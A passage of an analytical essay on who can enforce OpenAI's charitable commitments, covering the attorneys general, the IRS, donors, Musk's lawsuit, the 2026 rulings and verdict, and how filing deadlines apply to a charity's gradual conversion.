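Under either rule, the directors could weaken the clause more easily than they could strengthen it. Any investor with a right of consent would have refused to let them halve the return cap, or asked for something in return, but had good reason to let them remove the clause.

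Microsoft had bargaining power in the 2025 negotiations over OpenAI's new structure. That September, the two companies signed a nonbinding memorandum under which Microsoft could convert its investments into shares in the new corporation. Microsoft was protecting the value of its stake and had no comparable reason to ask OpenAI to keep the mission ahead of profit. Among those who had to agree to the new structure, only the Nonprofit's directors had a duty to raise that issue, and they were also seeking the change, though the attorneys general could raise it from outside.

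### Attorneys general and the IRS

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the clearest right to act, but they have many other charities to watch. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court let trustees sue partly because it saw practical problems in leaving all enforcement to one official.

Neither attorney general appears to have challenged the partnership in 2019. They had less to object to then, since the Nonprofit kept control and OpenAI told investors that the mission came first. In 2025, the attorneys general secured concessions while bargaining over a new structure, but did not try to enforce the old clause.

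The IRS could have threatened the Nonprofit's tax exemption, but revocation would have been a clumsy way to enforce the clause. The IRS applies tax law, and an organization can keep its exemption while ignoring a promise to help a rival laboratory. Revocation would also have taken money from the Nonprofit, which private investors would have been exploiting. The IRS keeps its examinations of taxpayers confidential, so the public would not normally know whether it had examined OpenAI. The Nonprofit was still a charity at the time of the recapitalization, so any earlier examination had not ended in revocation.

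### The public and the donors

Members of the public had the weakest rights to enforce the clause, despite having the strongest interest in it. In California courts, being one of the many people a charitable trust could help is not enough to let someone sue over it. According to *Holt*, charities could otherwise face "harassing litigation" from anybody who disliked their decisions.

The public could still ask an attorney general to act, as Public Citizen and the coalition of nonprofits did, and so could OpenAI's competitors. In December 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, texted Musk that Meta had written to California's attorney general in support of Musk's lawsuit, according to trial exhibits collected on Hugging Face. Meta had a commercial reason to want OpenAI in trouble, but an attorney general can still judge its argument on the merits.

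Donors usually cannot get their money back, so most have little to gain from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, the donor who did sue OpenAI, was also a founder who had lost a struggle for control of it, and by then he owned a competitor, xAI.

### The January 2026 ruling

Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use property for the particular charitable purpose it was given for. He said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI asked Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in the case, to rule for it without a trial, but she refused on 15 January 2026.

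OpenAI's first objection was that Musk had no standing, or right to bring the claim, because a donor who has given money away no longer has enough interest in it. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that courts often follow, supported this view. It excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from those who could sue to enforce a charitable one. The 2012 edition expressly includes the settlor. OpenAI argued that California had never adopted the change, but Gonzalez Rogers found that California courts regularly rely on the newer edition.

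She also pointed out that a California court had let a donor sue in 2005, before the new edition. A foundation had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the money was to go to another medical school if UCLA failed to meet the gift's conditions. The foundation said that UCLA had not hired anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court rejected that argument.

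OpenAI next argued that Musk had given the money indirectly. His early gifts went through YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, and later ones through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can advise the fund on which charities to give it to. OpenAI relied on a federal appeals court's decision against a donor who had sued Charles Schwab over the fees on a donor-advised fund.

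Gonzalez Rogers thought that case was different because the donor was complaining about how the fund charged him, while Musk was complaining about what OpenAI did with a gift he had advised the funds to make. She wrote that siding with OpenAI would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". Donor-advised funds are a common way to give, so this part of the ruling could matter to many charities besides OpenAI.

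OpenAI also argued that California's statute on charity lawsuits did not apply to a Delaware corporation. The judge rejected this because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets and done most of its work in California.

OpenAI's best objection was that Musk had given money for its general purposes, which does not create a trust. Under the Restatement, a gift to a hospital creates a trust if the donor gives it for a specific purpose such as medical research. Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk's two terms could be specific enough even though they matched what OpenAI already was. She left for trial the question of whether he had actually attached them to his donations.

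The evidence on that point was mixed. Before donating, Musk told Altman that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described plans for a "pure play" nonprofit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk acknowledged on the witness stand that no contract set the terms of his donation. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. In November 2015 he had also told Altman in writing that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better, and in 2017 he tried to set up a for-profit that he would control. He would have had difficulty proving that everyone understood OpenAI's nonprofit form as a condition of his gifts.

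A complete victory for Musk would not have enforced the priority clause either. His two terms did not include safety, the stop-and-assist promise or the ranking of the Charter above profit, and he had made most of his gifts before OpenAI published the Charter.

If other courts follow the ruling, it gives large donors a way to act when an attorney general does not. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

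### The claims that went to trial

Musk originally made 26 claims. By April 2026, four remained against OpenAI for the first trial, according to its court filing (OpenAI, 2026): unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense), fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust. Musk dropped his fraud claims just before jury selection (Fortune, 2026), leaving unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. A claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also remained.

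Once Musk dropped the fraud claims, he no longer had to prove that Altman and Brockman had knowingly lied to him. Brockman's private notes were most useful on that issue. The two remaining claims concerned what OpenAI had done with the charity, and both had filing deadlines.

### What Musk knew, and when

Musk sued on 5 August 2024. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two years for unjust enrichment, so the cutoff dates were 5 August 2021 and 5 August 2022 respectively (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The events of 2019 were well before both dates. Either period could start later only if Musk had not discovered the wrong and had no good reason to discover it.

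| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk began to suspect that OpenAI's other founders were swindling him, by his own later testimony |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sent him the draft term sheet for OpenAI LP, and he did not reply |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman sent him the draft announcement, and he did not reply |
| 11 March 2019 | Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in the for-profit |
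| July 2019 | Microsoft publicly announced its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk made his last payment and wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for the charitable trust claim |
| 5 August 2022 | Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sued |

On 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI LP was announced, Musk saw press coverage of it and asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". This request is especially damaging to his case because it shows that he knew about the for-profit arm that day and cared enough to distance himself from it.

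Musk's explanation was that he had not read all of the term sheet. In an interview by Bennett and Holmes for PBS NewsHour, the Washington Post reporter Gerrit De Vynck said Musk had testified that he read only the first page of some of the documents he received. That is a weak excuse for the term sheet, because the purple warning box for investors was at the top. Birchall, his wealth manager, had also looked at it and recognized a for-profit structure, and Zilis was on the board. What they knew does not prove what Musk knew, but he could easily have asked them.

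Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its disclosures were "bare bones". According to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, he argued that OpenAI had hidden both the fact that the profit cap was so high as to be "illusory" and how much of the Nonprofit's property and staff it had moved to the for-profit. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the specifics of the cap.

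Musk's complaint about the cap is the weaker of the two. The draft announcement said that first-round returns were limited to 100 times the investment, so he could see that the cap was generous. The combined cap of more than $250 billion probably did not exist yet.

The transfer of assets is more serious. OpenAI had announced that most of its staff now worked for OpenAI LP, but a donor could have read this without realizing that the Nonprofit had also given up almost all the intellectual property his gifts had paid for. A careful donor might have asked what assets had moved with the staff, but it is less clear that the law should expect every donor to ask.

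At trial, Musk described three phases of gradually realizing what was happening, the last beginning around 2022. The Ringer (2026) thought he described them lazily and made little impression on the jury. He said Microsoft's $10 billion deal had finally convinced him. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". That post was within both time limits, but it closely resembled what he had written in September 2020.

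According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), he also argued that the breach was not complete until the 2023 deal removed the cap on profits. But OpenAI kept the caps until October 2025. He would have had a better argument if he had said that the yearly increases in Microsoft's cap seriously reduced what the Nonprofit could expect to receive, and that nobody could have sued over them before 2023.

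### The verdict of 18 May 2026

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both claims. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims from the bench. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, which could not succeed without such a breach.

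Jurors were to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form if they found that both claims were brought too late. Chakraborty lists the questions they left unanswered: whether the defendants were liable, whether Microsoft had helped, whether Musk's delay had unfairly harmed the defendants, and whether his own conduct should defeat his claims. The last question included OpenAI's allegation that he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business.

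No one has decided whether OpenAI's 2019 conversion breached a charitable trust. In January the judge ruled only that there was enough of a dispute for a trial, and the attorneys general made no finding about 2019 when they agreed not to object to the recapitalization. The judge had not ruled on whether OpenAI's conduct was lawful, though De Vynck expected the company to tell critics that a judge had "signed off" on its situation.

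Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called it a substantive decision that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them against a competitor. The jury did decide a disputed question of fact by rejecting Musk's account of when he had reason to sue. But it did not have to decide why he waited, so Savitt was attributing his own theory to the jurors.

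The verdict therefore did not settle the arguments on the merits. Musk's lawyer Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the Nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded charities in the world. That is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI left the charity poor, but a weaker answer to the charge that it abandoned the charity's purpose, because a charity can be well funded and still stop pursuing its purpose.

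The trial also did not examine whether OpenAI had kept its promises about safe AI. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on AI safety, saying that a trial about AI harming humanity might happen one day, but "that is not this trial".

She told the parties that a short written ruling would follow her oral decision. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported on 26 May, in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, that his lawyers were preparing the appeal. According to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, the judge suggested that Musk would have difficulty because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact. Appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. If Musk won, he would probably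 get only another chance to prove his case.

The judge had set aside Musk's antitrust claims for a second phase. Swift and Wilts (2026) reported on 10 July, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, that he had won an order that could lead the court to consider them. Those claims are about competition between AI companies and would not settle whether OpenAI kept its commitments as a charity.

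### Gradual change and filing deadlines

A filing deadline works best when a single wrong occurs on a known date. OpenAI changed over six years, so a donor who objected to the final result would have struggled to know when to sue.

Suppose that Daniel, a donor to the charity for clean rivers, has three years to sue over any breach. In the first year, the charity forms the partnership in which Maria invests. In the third, it moves its engineers and its patent into the partnership. In the fifth, it gives a bottling company exclusive rights to the filter, and in the eighth, it removes the limit on investors' returns.

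If Daniel sues in the first year, the charity can reply that it still controls the partnership and has paid nothing to anyone. He would be asking a judge to stop something that might turn out well. If he waits until the eighth year, the charity can reply that he has known about the partnership for seven years.

Daniel's best option might be to treat the last step as a separate breach with its own deadline. But then he can challenge only that step, and the charity will describe it as a small change to a business that has existed for years. The judge may then compare each step only with the one before it, and never compare the eighth year with the charity's original purpose.

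If Musk had sued in March 2019, OpenAI could have pointed to the Nonprofit's control, the caps, the priority clause and its lack of a commercial product. By 2024 the change was much easier to see, but the jury found that he had sued too late. The jurors did not have to say which event should have alerted him, so a future donor cannot tell from the verdict how early to sue.

The discovery rule, which delays the deadline until the plaintiff has reason to know of the wrong, only partly solves this. It helps a donor when a charity hides what it is doing, but much less when the charity announces each step and describes it favorably. A partial announcement can benefit the charity by giving donors enough information to start the limitations period but not enough to show them how much has changed.

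Musk complained that the ruling would reward anyone who could keep "the looting quiet for a few years", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. His criticism does not fit the 2019 partnership very well, since OpenAI announced it on its website and Altman sent Musk a copy in advance. It fits the transfer of intellectual property better.

Deadlines still make sense, because memories fade and other people make plans assuming that an arrangement is lawful. Lawyers in 2026 were questioning witnesses about conversations from 2017. In the spring of 2019, a court could have unwound OpenAI LP fairly easily, because Microsoft had not yet invested. By August 2024, Microsoft had put in $13 billion, and many employees had taken jobs partly in return for interests in the business.

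A deadline also stops a plaintiff from waiting to see whether a venture succeeds. Musk's expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his $38 million in donations, a claim that would have been worth very little if OpenAI had failed. Whatever his motives, Musk complained publicly in 2020 but did not sue until OpenAI had become valuable and he had started a competitor.

These arguments are strongest when the person who delays is the one who loses. Musk had asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, so if there was a breach, his delay mainly hurt the public, who had no right to sue earlier. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly argues that the case exposed the weakness of relying on private enforcers. The attorneys general were not parties to the lawsuit, and the verdict did not decide what they could still do about the 2019 partnership,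 but by then they had made their own agreement with OpenAI.

Lawmakers could give donors longer to sue, or restart the clock whenever a charity transfers a large part of its assets. Either change would make a gradual conversion easier to challenge. It would also leave investors unsure for years whether their agreement with a charity would stand, so they would probably demand better terms.
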